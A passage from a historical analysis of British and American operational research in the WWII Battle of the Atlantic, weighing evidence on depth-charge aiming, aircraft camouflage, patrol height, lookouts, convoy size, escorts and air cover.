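The American calculations support the scientists' view. Increasing the TNT from 250 to 450 pounds raised the lethal radius only from 17½ to 25 feet, and an aircraft could carry nearly twice as many of the smaller bombs. For a given weight of bombs, the smaller type gave a markedly better chance of a kill, and the even lighter British charge did slightly better still. Coastal Command nevertheless also adopted a 600-pound bomb with a lethal radius of 28 feet, which k9kiwi's transcript lists alongside the 250-pound charge.

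According to the Air Ministry, though, the real progress came from finding out how badly crews were aiming. Crews thought they were placing their sticks of depth charges within about 20 yards in range and 10 in line, and the air staff considered this reasonable. The ORS then measured photographs of attacks, using the horizon and objects of known size to work out the scale. The true errors were 50 to 60 yards in range and about half that in line, which was more than even the scientists had guessed.

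Some of the error was systematic, so crews could correct it. Their instructions stressed aiming ahead of the U-boat to allow for its movement while the charges fell. The photographs showed sticks landing, on average, some 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. That was far too much, because a charge released from 50 feet exploded about five seconds later, and a diving boat making 6 knots would cover only about 50 feet in that time.

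After crews stopped doing this, another bias remained, along the aircraft's track. A British study of 43 photographed daylight attacks on visible boats, made between March and October 1943, found that the average stick landed 86 feet beyond the conning tower. The overshoot was worse in Liberators and Catalinas, whose pilots lost sight of the boat beneath them before release. If the errors followed a normal curve, removing the overshoot would have raised the range factor for the four-bomb stick in the worked example only from about 0.35 to 0.40. Most of the inaccuracy came from scatter, with an average error of 141 feet in range.

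The photographs were not a fair sample of attacks either. When an aircraft flew along the length of a U-boat, the plumes from the explosions often hid it, so some of the straightest attacks produced no usable picture. In the summer of 1943 analysts could measure only about a quarter of all attacks.

### Wider sticks, longer sticks and practice

The ORS used the measured errors to recalculate how far apart the charges in a stick should fall. It recommended increasing the spacing from 36 feet to 100, reversing Williams's original advice to tighten the pattern, and predicted that kills would rise from 19% of attacks to 26%. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943.

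American figures help to explain why a stick with gaps did better. In an attack at right angles to the U-boat, widening the spacing of a stick of four from 36 to 100 feet leaves gaps and lowers the chance of a kill from about 22% to 20%. But in an attack along the boat's length, each charge covers 190 feet of the aircraft's track, so charges 36 feet apart mostly cover the same water. Spacing them 100 feet apart raises the chance from about 27% to 39%. These figures again leave out the scatter of individual charges, which also favours a wider stick. When the Americans allowed for that scatter and for every angle of attack, they found that about 75 feet was best, and that somewhat wider or narrower spacing made little difference. They advised pilots to attack along the boat's track where convenient, but not to lose time getting into position. Better aim allowed closer spacing. Coastal Command's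 orders gave 100 feet for charges dropped by eye but 60 feet for a stick of six dropped with a bombsight.

Attacks with longer sticks also succeeded more often. Between July 1942 and July 1943, American crews using the 25-foot setting sank or seriously damaged a U-boat in 13% of attacks with one to three bombs, 21% with four, and 34% with five to twelve. The analysts concluded that holding bombs back was usually a mistake, and that a crew should drop as many as ten on the first attack if the chance of a second good one was below 25%. Coastal Command told crews on patrol to drop six, or everything if they carried fewer. Crews escorting convoys were to drop four and keep the rest so that they could go on protecting the convoy.

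Practice improved accuracy on the range. One American squadron made about 100 practice attacks per pilot on a towed target over three weeks. Its average overshoot fell from about 135 feet to 18, and its probable error in range from 98 feet to 40. In Coastal Command operations between May and December 1943, analysts rated 65% of attacks as good when the bomb aimer had dropped more than ten practice bombs in the previous month, compared with 51% when he had dropped fewer. They rated 15% of attacks as bad in the first group and 36% in the second. Keener or better-run crews may have practised more, so practice itself may not explain all of the difference.

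The ORS worked hard on an early low-level bombsight, but it failed because it worked only at one preset height and was too sensitive to errors in that height. The Mark III, which timed the release by how fast the target appeared to move, came into use in mid-1943 and succeeded, although the section had been rather pessimistic about it. By June 1944 average range errors with the Mark III were 130 feet, compared with 180 by eye, and kills were about 35% higher. These figures came from only 32 attacks and 16 photographs. Line errors also fell, from 56 feet to 33, though the sight should not have affected them, so either the crews who had it were better than average or the sample was too small to trust. Over the whole war, crews sank more U-boats by eye than with any sight.

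### How much the setting gained

Popular accounts credit the setting with a sudden rise in effectiveness. Weapons and Warfare reports that the success rate rose two to four times as soon as crews changed the setting. HistoryNet's American version reports that the effectiveness of air attacks instantly rose by a factor of five. Others give only the start and end of the long rise in kills per attack on visible boats, from 2 or 3% in 1941 to about 40% in 1944. Walton adds that the rate reached 60% against the few U-boats that aircraft found on the surface in the last months of the war.

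The figures for 1942 do not fit a sudden leap to near the later success rate. Lancaster University says 7% of attacks in the second half of that year sank a U-boat. Other accounts give about 15% for the middle of the year, possibly because they leave out the hopeless attacks on boats that had long since dived. On either figure, the success rate was less than half that of 1944, even though crews had the 25-foot setting and a stronger explosive called Torpex.

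The most nearly like-for-like British figures are Williams's 3.5% of all attacks, counting boats probably sunk, and Lancaster's 7%. Torpex and better camouflage must have contributed to this doubling. The American success rate also slightly more than doubled between the two halves of 1942. The fuze comparison suggests a smaller effect, since the British came about one and a half times as close to their predicted results as the Americans did, although both nominally used 25 feet. Only the 39 American attacks suggest a larger effect, and they include just one success. The change in setting seems to have roughly doubled the success rate in the conditions of 1942, while the whole rise from 1941 to 1944 was about sixteenfold.

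The later improvements still depended on the shallower setting. Better aim, wider sticks and bombsights all raised the chance of putting a charge close to a visible U-boat, but that did little good if the charge sank another 80 feet before exploding. If crews had learned to aim first and changed the setting last, the change would have appeared to make a much larger difference.

German tactics also contributed to the later rise. American kills rose from 5% of attacks in the second half of 1942 to 15% in the first seven months of 1943. The kill rate against fully surfaced boats hardly changed, at 24% and then 23%, but the number of targets that were fully surfaced rose from 17 of 167 to 52 of 150. Applying the 1942 kill rates to the 1943 mix of targets gives about 11%, so the change in targets accounts for more than half of the increase. Better surprise explains part of that change, but from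 April 1943 U-boats were also staying on the surface to fight aircraft with their guns. Coastal Command reminded pilots in its orders that most recent kills had been boats that did so.

In a well-known sequel to this story, the Germans mistake the new setting for a new explosive. Weapons and Warfare says survivors thought the British had doubled the weight of explosive in their charges, while HistoryNet says the Germans were convinced that the Americans had invented a deadlier explosive. Neither names a prisoner, an interrogation report or a German document. The Germans could have got the idea from the newspapers. *Highly Secret*, a press report of January 1942, repeated a rumour that British depth charges contained something 47 times more powerful than TNT, and TIME's *World War Secret Weapon* reported that Britain had disclosed a secret new ammunition already in use against U-boats. Any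 prisoner who suspected a new explosive in the summer of 1942 was also partly right, because Coastal Command had received charges filled with Torpex that April, three months before the 25-foot pistol.

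## What sighting records showed about aircraft paint, patrol height and lookouts

In April 1941, Blackett calculated on the back of an envelope that Coastal Command's crews should have been sighting four times as many U-boats as they were. Stephen Budiansky quotes his recollection in Smithsonian magazine's *Paint it White*. Blackett could think of two explanations. Either the boats were spending most of their time submerged, or they were travelling on the surface but about four out of five spotted the aircraft first and dived unseen. U-boat prisoners said they seldom submerged unless they had sighted an aircraft, so he thought the second explanation was probably right.

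"Four out of five" was a loose figure, since crews who sighted a quarter of the boats missed three out of four. Nobody had observed the missed boats, so their number depended on the estimated positions on the wall chart and the distance at which a crew should have been able to see a U-boat. Blackett's explanation also left out a third possibility, that some boats stayed on the surface and the aircrew failed to notice them.

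Sightings could also fall sharply when U-boats stayed submerged. *Offensive Search*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's history, describes a similar comparison that American analysts later made for patrols off Morocco. Crews made 5 of an expected 83 contacts within 200 miles of land, and 16 of an expected 50 between 400 and 800 miles out. The analysts thought U-boats near the air bases were being cautious and spending much of their time under water.

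### The boats that were already diving

The ORS sorted all the sightings that aircrews had made up to May 1941 by what the U-boat was doing when the crew first saw it. Nearly 40% of the boats were already diving, and another 20% had only their periscopes showing. According to the Air Ministry, at least 60% of the boats had therefore seen the aircraft first. A few of those at periscope depth may have dived for another reason, such as to stalk a ship, but a boat that was still diving had very likely just seen the aircraft.

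If Blackett was right about the missing boats, another 300 dived unseen for every 100 that crews sighted. Crews caught 60 of those 100 diving or at periscope depth, so 360 of every 400 boats, or 90%, would have seen the aircraft first. That figure depends on Blackett's estimate and his choice of explanation as well as on the records, which by themselves give 60%.

Nearly 30% of the U-boats still visible when attacked had been found in visibility of less than two miles, although such weather was much less common than that. Haze evidently made it harder for U-boats to detect aircraft, so their crews were probably relying mainly on sight. Some boats also failed to dive in good visibility, so their lookouts were far from perfect.

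The scientists concluded that helping aircrews see farther in clear weather would produce more sightings but only slightly more attacks, because most of the extra U-boats they spotted would still dive before the aircraft arrived. To get many more attacks, Coastal Command also had to make its aircraft harder to see.

### Black aircraft against a bright sky

Many of Coastal Command's aircraft had come from Bomber Command, which painted them matt black to hide them from searchlights. By day, a black aircraft stood out against the sky. In Budiansky's account, an RAF wing commander asked Blackett what colour the aircraft were while the two were discussing the sighting problem.

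Others had raised the question of camouflage before the ORS existed. In April 1940 the MP Geoffrey Mander asked in Parliament whether Coastal Command's aircraft would get camouflage better suited to flying over water (Hansard, 1940). Captain Balfour replied for the government that the flying boats already had it, but that landplanes also needed hiding on their airfields. In spring 1941 Coastal Command's No. 15 Group asked permission to paint the undersides of its Wellingtons and Whitleys light blue. The scientists encouraged these experiments. The command tried white undersides that September, according to Lancaster University, and by the end of the year it had adopted white for the undersides and sides. Aircraft that might meet searchlights stayed black, and those in regions of strong sunlight had dark grey sides.

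White paint could not make an aircraft invisible. Under an overcast sky, the underside is lit by light reflected off the sea, which the Air Ministry puts at about one twentieth the intensity of light from the sky. Even if white paint reflected all of this light, the underside would still be 95% darker than the sky behind it, compared with close to 100% for black paint.

When an object is too far away to have a visible shape, the eye responds roughly to its contrast multiplied by its apparent area. In clear air, the distance at which a lookout can see it therefore varies with the square root of its contrast. Reducing an aircraft's contrast with the sky from 100% to 95% would shorten that distance by only 2 or 3%. The trials suggested a reduction of a fifth, which would require the aircraft to look about 36% as bright as the sky. The white sides may explain much of the difference, because they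 catch light directly from the sky. An aircraft flying at 2,000 feet is only about 4 degrees above the horizon when five miles away, so a lookout sees it nearly side-on or head-on. The scientists also considered putting lamps on the undersides, but the aircraft could not supply enough power.

### How much the white paint gained

Accounts of the result differ, partly because they report different measures. Budiansky writes that in tests white paint cut by a fifth the average maximum distance at which an aircraft could be seen. From this, E. J. Williams calculated that sightings and sinkings would rise by 30%. Lancaster University also says that a white aircraft could get about 20% closer than a black one without being detected, and that the white aircraft sighted 40% more U-boats before they submerged. But it warns against relying on these tests, because the conditions were very poor. Walton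 says the paint brought a 20% improvement in detecting boats that had not yet submerged.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how cutting the distance at which lookouts notice an aircraft by a fifth could produce nearly the gain that Williams predicted. Suppose that aircrews can see a U-boat from five miles away, and that U-boat lookouts notice a black aircraft at distances spread evenly between zero and ten miles. If we ignore the time a boat takes to dive, half of the boats will have dived before the crew can see them. If white paint shortens all the lookouts' distances by a fifth, they run from zero to eight miles, and the crew catches five eighths of the boats on the surface instead of half, a gain of 25%.

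Walton and Lancaster University both draw on Waddington's book about the section's work. Lancaster University's pages on visual problems roughly follow one of his chapters, according to their *Acknowledgements*. Walton may have restated the 20% change in distance as a change in detections, or his 20% may be a separate result from operations. The Air Ministry's history describes the paint at length but gives no figure for its effect. The best-supported figure is therefore the trial result, in which the paint cut the distance at which a U-boat's crew saw the aircraft by a fifth. A resulting gain of 20 to 30% in boats caught on the surface is a reasonable estimate, but it is mostly a prediction.

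The popular claim that white paint doubled sightings, repeated in Lancaster University's *OR against the U-boat*, has much less support. It may come from a comparison like Budiansky's, in which crews needed 700 flying hours per sighting in the winter and 350 by the summer of 1941. He credits the new camouflage "and other improvements". But Coastal Command only began trying white undersides that September, so white paint cannot have caused this change. No. 15 Group's light blue might have contributed a little. Better light in summer and monthly changes in the number of U-boats in the search areas could also have affected the sighting rate.

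Even with the right dates, a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the paint. Walton notes that the ORS thought worse training of U-boat crews might have contributed to the improvement. As the U-boat fleet grew, inexperienced lookouts could have missed more approaching aircraft of any colour. A fair test would have required flying black and white aircraft over the same waters in the same weeks, much as American crews happened to use two depth settings in late 1942. The aircraft that stayed black under the new scheme could not serve as the comparison because they were meant for different work.

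### Flying higher

A crew could also see more by flying higher, because the horizon is farther away and more of a U-boat's wake is visible. The American analysts calculated the effect on sweep width, the width of the strip that an aircraft in effect searches. With 15 miles' visibility, the sweep width would be 8 miles at 500 feet, 10 at 1,000 feet and 12 at 5,000 feet. With 3 miles' visibility, climbing above 1,000 feet would gain nothing.

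They then compared this with sightings in the Bay of Biscay in May 1943, counted per 100 sorties (flights by one aircraft):

| Visibility | Patrols at 0–2,000 feet | Patrols above 2,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 miles | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 5–12 miles | 14 | 26 |
| Over 12 miles | 22 | 37 |

In the clearest weather, the higher patrols made 68% more sightings than the lower ones, which is more than the theory predicts even for a climb from 500 feet to 5,000. U-boat lookouts may have tended to scan the horizon and so missed aircraft approaching from higher up. The high and low patrols may also have differed in other ways, such as the type of aircraft or its radar. Sorting the sorties by visibility removes the most obvious difference, the weather, since crews can search from high up only when the air is clear enough.

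The drawback of patrolling higher was that an aircraft had to come down to attack, which might give the U-boat time to dive. The analysts checked this with Coastal Command's records for June to November 1943. Of the boats sighted from below 2,000 feet, 46% were still Class A targets (visible, or submerged for less than 15 seconds) when the aircraft attacked, compared with 40% for patrols at 2,000 to 4,000 feet. For patrols above 4,000 feet, the analysts' table gives 18 out of 38, which is 47%, but prints the percentage as 41. With either figure, there is no sign that the chance of a good attack kept falling with height.

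American attacks in the second half of 1942 also showed little difference in damage. Crews patrolling below 2,000 feet damaged or sank a U-boat in 10 of 91 attacks (11%), and crews above that height did so in 6 of 68 (9%). There were too few successes to rule out a true rate for the higher patrols half that for the lower ones. The Class A figures are stronger evidence. If they also applied in May 1943, high patrols in clear weather would have produced about 54% more Class A attacks per sortie, even after allowing for the slightly lower share of boats caught in time.

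Radar crews also argued about how high to fly. Theory and trials suggested that the range at which radar could detect a submarine grew with the square root of the aircraft's height, so the air staff wanted crews to fly high. Some squadrons objected that at 5,000 feet the "sea returns", echoes from the waves that cluttered the radar screen, spread so far that they hid any U-boat within range.

The ORS found from operational reports that the objectors were largely right. Above about 500 to 1,000 feet, detection range grew much more slowly than the theory predicted, while the range of the sea returns did grow with the square root of height. The best height was the one with the largest gap between the two ranges. For the metre-wave radar then in use, crews gained little or nothing by going above 2,000 feet, and in rough seas they did better lower down. The scientists, the radar designers and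 the headquarters signals staff went on arguing until the autumn of 1942, when U-boats began carrying search receivers that detected the radar. For later radar sets, Coastal Command chose the height from operational results.

### Looking out for ten hours

By day, crews with radar still depended heavily on their eyes. American patrols off the East Coast between May and October 1942 needed 660 daytime hours per contact without radar and 466 with it. Off Trinidad that autumn, they needed 470 hours without it and 600 with it, though those figures come from only seven contacts.

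One member of the ORS worked full-time on lookouts. He visited air stations to teach crews how to scan the sea regularly and what to look for, and urged them to take turns in an organised way. He also pressed headquarters for better lookout positions, clear window panels and windscreen wipers.

Binoculars increased sighting range by about 45%, but some squadrons that used them credited them with only about 8% of sightings, according to Lancaster University's *Improving Sighting Efficiency*. They were heavy, and crews complained of tired eyes even after an ORS man invented a holder to take the weight. Crews mostly used them to inspect something they had already spotted.

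The scientists also compared where crews saw U-boats with where they should have seen them. Lookouts were not scanning widely enough to the sides. Correcting this would improve their chances of a sighting by 20%, so instructors began to stress wider scanning in training. Within 35 degrees of the sun, glare cut sightings to 40% of the predicted number. Coastal Command let pilots change their heading to avoid the glare, which required no new equipment.

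The effect of boredom on lookouts was harder to measure. Crews made sightings at about the same rate throughout a ten-hour flight. Some officials took this as a sign that crews were always alert, but the ORS thought they were inattentive the whole time and suggested serving better meals. The steady rate fits either explanation, and one cannot tell which is right without knowing how many boats an alert crew would have seen. If lookouts were taking turns, the rate could also have stayed steady even if each person spotted less as their watch went on.

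Early in 1944 the section used a better method to test radar operators. It worked out how far into a watch each radar contact occurred, then adjusted for the smaller number of watches that lasted that long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 watches reach their 15th minute and 50 reach their 70th. Operators who stay equally alert should make half as many contacts in the 70th minute as in the 15th. If they make only a tenth as many, their performance has fallen to a fifth of what it was.

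Operators did best about a quarter of an hour into a watch. Their performance then fell rapidly and stayed low after about 40 minutes. A change in the quality of U-boat crews could hardly explain this, because it would affect the start of a watch as much as the end. Psychologists at Cambridge studied the problem independently, and both they and the operational researchers recommended watches of no more than half an hour. Watches had averaged well over an hour, and Coastal Command settled on 45 minutes.

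Some operators were poor even when fresh. According to Walton, the ORS found that those in the bottom 15% of their training classes never detected a U-boat, and it introduced tests to remove weak operators during training. Contacts were so rare that one operator's failure to make any was weak evidence of poor skill. If 100 equally good operators could each expect one contact, about 37 would have none by chance. But if 30 operators should have made about 30 contacts between them and made none, something other than luck was responsible. The cause could still have been their postings, if the weakest students tended to go to squadrons that met fewer U-boats.

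## What loss records showed about convoy size

In the autumn of 1942, while the services argued over long-range aircraft, Blackett's group at the Admiralty looked for changes the navy could make quickly with the ships it already had. One possibility was to change convoy size. The Admiralty believed large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It thought about 40 merchant ships was best and did not allow more than 60, according to Weapons and Warfare, which quotes Blackett's account.

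Seamen had some reason to distrust large convoys, which were clumsy to turn and hard to signal to. An official dispatch on the Arctic route, printed in The Gazette, warned that a large convoy in midwinter would probably not stay together.

The navy also had a rule that every convoy should have three escorts, plus one for every ten merchant ships. A convoy of 20 therefore needed five escorts, and a convoy of 60 needed nine. Nobody seemed to know where the rule had come from, and Blackett saw that it did not fit the belief that small convoys were safer. If three convoys of 20 sailed together and kept their escorts, the 60 ships would have 15 escorts, six more than the rule required.

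McCue writes that Blackett came to the question of convoy size indirectly, after being asked to measure how well escorts and aircraft protected convoys. Blackett's group divided two years of convoys into those with fewer than 40 ships and those with more. The smaller convoys averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, while the larger ones averaged 54 and lost 1.1%. On average, a smaller convoy therefore lost about 0.8 ships and a larger one about 0.6.

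Blackett expected resistance, so the group spent several more weeks collecting evidence, including accounts from captured U-boat crewmen. Before making his recommendation, he asked himself what size of convoy he would want his children to cross in. After "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic.

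Blackett's group might have found out much sooner that larger convoys lost a smaller share of their ships. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, the naval staff historian David Waters (2023) describes figures printed in 1918 and kept in the basement of the building where he believed the group worked. Atlantic convoys that year averaged 15 ships and through convoys in the Mediterranean 7.5, and the Mediterranean loss rate was exactly double the Atlantic rate. Waters thinks the group could have used these records to settle the matter within hours in early 1942. That seems optimistic, since loss rates in two different seas could differ for many reasons, but the figures would have been a good reason to investigate the effect of convoy size.

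### Why a larger convoy should be safer

A convoy is easier to find than a single ship, but not in proportion to its size. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's history, gives American estimates of the difference. Submarines found ships mostly by eye, and often by their smoke. If a lookout can see a ship at 4 miles and its smoke at 24, and each ship makes smoke a tenth of the time, the average sighting range is 6 miles for a lone ship and about 23 for a convoy of 64, where some ship is nearly always smoking. Aircraft radar, by contrast, detected large Atlantic convoys only 10 to 25% farther away than single ships.

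As a compromise, the analysts took detection range to grow with the cube root of the number of ships, n. Grouping n ships leaves one target in place of n, and submarines can detect it from n^(1/3) times as far away:

contacts in convoy ÷ contacts sailing alone = n^(1/3) ÷ n = n^(−2/3)

For 64 ships this is 4/64, or one sixteenth. For 30 ships it is about a tenth, although the smoke figures alone would give an eighth.

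The submarine must then get past the escorts. The analysts guessed that it would reach a firing position about half as often as against a lone ship, after allowing for how slow and unwieldy a convoy is. Once there, it has more to hit. In their example, ships 140 yards long follow one another at intervals of 800 yards, so a torpedo crossing a column at random has a 17.5% chance of hitting one. Fired from 2,000 yards to the side, a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards crosses three columns:

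chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − 0.175)³ = 0.44

Four torpedoes fired into a convoy would score 1.76 hits on average and sink perhaps one to one and a half ships, about twice as many as an attack on a lone ship would. A torpedo can cross only three or four columns of ships before it stops, so adding more columns does not increase the losses from an attack.

In theory, a 30-ship convoy should lose a tenth as many ships as 30 ships sailing independently, because it is contacted a tenth as often, each contact is half as likely to lead to an approach, and each approach sinks twice as many ships. In American waters in early 1942, monthly losses were 4% in convoy and 20% for independent ships, so the convoy rate was a fifth of the independent rate, twice what the theory predicted. The analysts attributed the difference to wolf packs and suggested that each contact brought in one extra U-boat on average.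 That is plausible, but they chose the number of extra boats to make the theory match the records.

The actual ratio may also understate the benefit. Ships too fast for a U-boat to overtake had about a tenth of the losses of slow ones, according to the preceding chapter, *Safety of Independent Shipping*. Once slow ships join convoys, the ships still sailing alone are faster than average, which makes independent sailing look safer than it is.

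The British also had an argument about escorts, which, according to McCue, another analyst supplied only after Blackett had found the pattern in the records. Escorts guard a convoy's perimeter, and a convoy with four times as many merchant ships covers four times the area but has a perimeter only twice as long. Blackett's group concluded that a U-boat's chance of getting through depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. A U-boat that got through sank the same number of ships in a large convoy as in a small one, because both had more targets than it could attack. U-boats also sighted large and small convoys about equally often.

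Four convoys of 20 ships, each with five escorts, could instead sail as one convoy of 80 ships with all 20 escorts. The escorts would then be twice as close together. If that halved a U-boat's chance of getting through, each U-boat that found the large convoy would sink half as many ships as it would from a small one. U-boats would also have only one convoy to find instead of four, so total losses would fall to an eighth.

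The same geometry suggests that the old escort rule was better than its reputation. A 60-ship convoy has 1.7 times the perimeter of a 20-ship convoy, and the rule gave it 1.8 times the escorts. The two were about equally well guarded and should have lost the same number of ships, so the larger convoy's percentage loss should have been a third of the smaller one's.

### What the records could prove

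The best American test covered 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, spending about a week each in the area:

| Merchant ships in convoy | Escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Days with a sinking, per convoy | Ships sunk on each such day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

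Convoys of every size lost about one ship each. The largest convoys had about three times as many ships as the smallest, so each of their ships was about a third as likely to be lost.

The analysts acknowledged that the losses were too few for statistical certainty. If the convoys were spread evenly over the three sizes, each group had fewer than 20 days with a sinking. Large convoys might have tended to lose 50 percent more ships than small ones without the difference showing in so small a sample. But for ships to be no safer in large convoys, those convoys would have had to lose three times as many ships as small ones, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

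U-boats sank 160 ships in the study area, or 1.4 per convoy. The table's figure differs, probably because it leaves out stragglers. If large convoys had more stragglers, this omission would make their losses look lower than they were. The analysts found little sign that large convoys had more stragglers, probably because most ships fell behind through engine trouble, which does not depend on convoy size.

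Speed, another possible bias, probably does not explain the advantage of large convoys. On northerly routes between October 1942 and May 1943, convoys making 9½ knots lost an average of 1.3 ships and those making 7 knots lost 1.9, although U-boats sighted both equally often. But fast and slow convoys were about the same size that winter, averaging between 36 and 41 ships.

A separate comparison of 42 wolf-pack attacks in 1941 and 1942 also found no clear trend. Each U-boat sank an average of 0.7 ships from convoys of 15 to 24, 1.1 from convoys of 25 to 44, and 0.9 from convoys of 45 to 54. Only two attacks were on larger convoys. The online transcription gives the average size in the 45-to-54 group as 78.3 ships, which is impossible and probably a misreading of 48.3.

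Among small convoys, losses rose with convoy size. Between July 1942 and March 1943, American submarines sank an average of 0.23 ships per encounter with a lone Japanese vessel, 0.71 per encounter with a convoy of five and 1.07 with a convoy of ten. The figures for larger convoys are erratic, but the average for convoys of 15 to 20 was hardly higher, at 1.10. This fits the idea that a submarine's sinkings from a large convoy are limited by its opportunities to attack rather than by the number of ships present.

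The records support the conclusion about size better than they support the perimeter argument. In the study of 114 convoys, the largest had almost the same number of escorts as the smallest, so their escorts must have been much farther apart. By the British reasoning, more U-boats should have got through. Sinkings per attack day were slightly higher for the largest convoys, at 2.3 compared with 1.9, but the numbers are too small to tell whether thinner screens were the reason.

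Later losses cannot show how much the new orders achieved. McCue writes that convoy losses fell dramatically after Blackett's advice, but more escorts, more aircraft and better radar arrived in the same months. After that, U-boats sank very few ships in convoys of any size. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Capros not convoy counterattack and destroy* (1956), Roskill counts twelve between September 1943 and May 1944.

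### How much escorts and aircraft helped

Records of wolf-pack attacks in 1941 and 1942 also gave the Americans a measure of what extra escorts were worth:

| Escorts with the convoy | Average number | Ships sunk per U-boat in the pack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| 5–9 | 6.7 | 0.75 |
| 10–15 | 11.1 | 0.34 |

The analysts drew a straight line through these points. It started at 1.2 ships per U-boat with no escorts and fell by about 0.075 for each escort added, reaching zero at 16. They expected the actual figure to level off at perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 ships, since they did not believe that 16 escorts would stop every attack. They wondered whether such a strong escort might frighten U-boats off.

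The navy tended to send more escorts where it expected more trouble, which would make escorts look less useful than they were. On the other hand, the larger escort groups may have been better trained, for instance in the counter-tactics taught in war games in Liverpool. These figures also cover only what happened once a pack attacked, so they leave out the times when escorts drove off a shadowing U-boat before the pack could gather.

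The analysts measured the effect of air cover by comparing days with and without it between August and December 1942, counting only days when U-boats were in contact with a convoy. On 38 days with cover, U-boats torpedoed 23 ships, or 0.60 a day. On 43 days without it, they torpedoed 75, or 1.75 a day. The packs were of similar size, averaging 4.9 boats on days with cover and 5.5 on days without. Four aircraft a day, staying about two hours each, apparently cut losses by two thirds. Weapons and Warfare says that eight hours of cover a day cut losses by one third, but this may be a mistake for *to* one third.

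The analysts were quite confident that aircraft caused the difference, since the same convoys appeared in both groups. But the days without air cover probably fell mostly in mid-ocean, where Dönitz preferred to fight, so location and the stage of the battle may explain some of the difference.

Roskill's figures for the war up to May 1943 look even more favourable to aircraft. U-boats sank 604 ships from convoys with surface escorts only, and 16 from convoys that also had air escort. But he does not say how many ships sailed under each kind of protection, or for how long, so loss rates cannot be calculated from these totals.

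### Thirty, sixty or ninety ships

Large convoys also let the navy concentrate the escorts and aircraft it had. To estimate the combined effect, the Americans imagined a port where ten merchant ships and one escort become ready every day. The navy can send 30 ships with three escorts every three days, 60 with six every six days, or 90 with nine every nine days. Each convoy spends six days in danger, and aircraft can provide a total of 12 hours of escort a day. With 30-ship convoys, two are in danger at any time, so each gets six hours of air escort a day. With 90-ship convoys, an average of two thirds of a convoy is in danger at any time, so each gets 18 hours a day while it is in danger.

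| Relative loss rate due to | 30 ships | 60 ships | 90 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy size | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Number of escorts | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Hours of air escort | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All three multiplied | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

By this calculation, a ship in a 90-ship convoy runs less than a tenth of the risk of one in a 30-ship convoy, with no more escorts or aircraft in total. The analysts concluded that convoys should be larger than they had normally been, even in the Atlantic.

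The aircraft figures affect this result the most and have the least evidence behind them. The analysts sketched the curve from general reasoning and checked it against a single point, the comparison of days with and without air cover. Without the aircraft row, the 90-ship convoy's relative loss is 0.31.

The escort row also does not account for the larger convoy's longer perimeter. Nine escorts around 90 ships are spaced about as widely as five around 30. If spacing is what matters, the escort factor is about 0.83 instead of 0.55, and the overall figure rises from 0.09 to 0.14, which is still about a sevenfold advantage.

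### What convoys cost

Larger, less frequent convoys reduce the amount of cargo a fleet can carry, because ships spend more time in port. A ship waits on average half the interval between convoys, and larger convoys crowd the docks when they arrive. In an American example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port. If larger convoys raise the time in port to 20 days, each cycle takes 30 days instead of 25. The Americans put the loss of carrying capacity at 20%, though on these numbers it is nearer 17%. Either figure is equivalent to losing at least a sixth of the fleet at once, so larger convoys are worthwhile only if they save a comparable number of ships.

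The analysts also found that sailing in convoy at all reduced how much ships could carry. In American coastal shipping in June 1943, when convoys were fairly small and left about every five days, ships in convoy carried only 69% of what they could have carried independently. They spent 43% of their time in port, nearly half of it waiting for a convoy to form, and could have saved 19% of their time at sea by sailing alone at their own speed.

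Independent ships carry more at first, but U-boats sink them faster. The analysts assumed that independent ships would suffer losses of 20% per month at sea and ships in convoy 4%. Allowing for time in port, that is about 13% and 2% per calendar month. After three months, losses have reduced the independent fleet's monthly cargo to that of the convoyed fleet. Because of its early lead, its total cargo delivered stays ahead for another three or four months. The analysts concluded that independent sailing would deliver more cargo in a war lasting less than about seven months.

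By then, on the same assumptions, the independent fleet would have lost 63% of its ships and the convoyed fleet 15%. A navy that wrongly expected a short war would be in a terrible position, so the analysts advised caution. Their case for independent sailing is stronger where there are few U-boats or the ships are fast.

### Firing at the whole convoy

All the arguments for large convoys assumed that U-boats would keep attacking as before, with each captain slipping past the escorts and choosing his own targets. In September 1940 the Admiralty's anti-submarine staff considered an alternative open to the Germans, in which a U-boat stayed about 8,000 yards from a convoy's centre and fired at the whole mass of ships. They called this "browning", a term from game shooting. They estimated that 70 to 95% of torpedoes fired at a 45-ship convoy from just ahead of the beam would hit a ship.

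The escorts' perimeter offers little protection against this attack, because the U-boat does not have to cross it. The convoy's depth also becomes a weakness. Seen from the side, a convoy four times as large has twice as many ships behind one another, so a torpedo passing through is about twice as likely to hit one. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that a ship in the larger convoy goes from half as vulnerable to twice as vulnerable, but those figures describe the number of ships lost in one attack, not the risk to each ship. The larger convoy takes twice as many hits but has four times as many ships. If four convoys were combined into one and the same number of U-boats attacked each convoy they found, total losses would fall to a half instead of an eighth, so large convoys would still be safer, but by much less.

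To see how well the tactic might have worked, the three researchers used a computer model from Lloyd's master's thesis, *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII* (2021). They calibrated it on two successful German attacks, one on SC 107, a slow convoy of 42 ships, in November 1942, and the other on TM 1, a convoy of nine tankers, in January 1943. The model simulated torpedo fire from the U-boats' actual positions at the actual times, with random errors based on post-war studies of German accuracy. The researchers adjusted the model until it reproduced the historical results, then kept those settings and changed the tactics.

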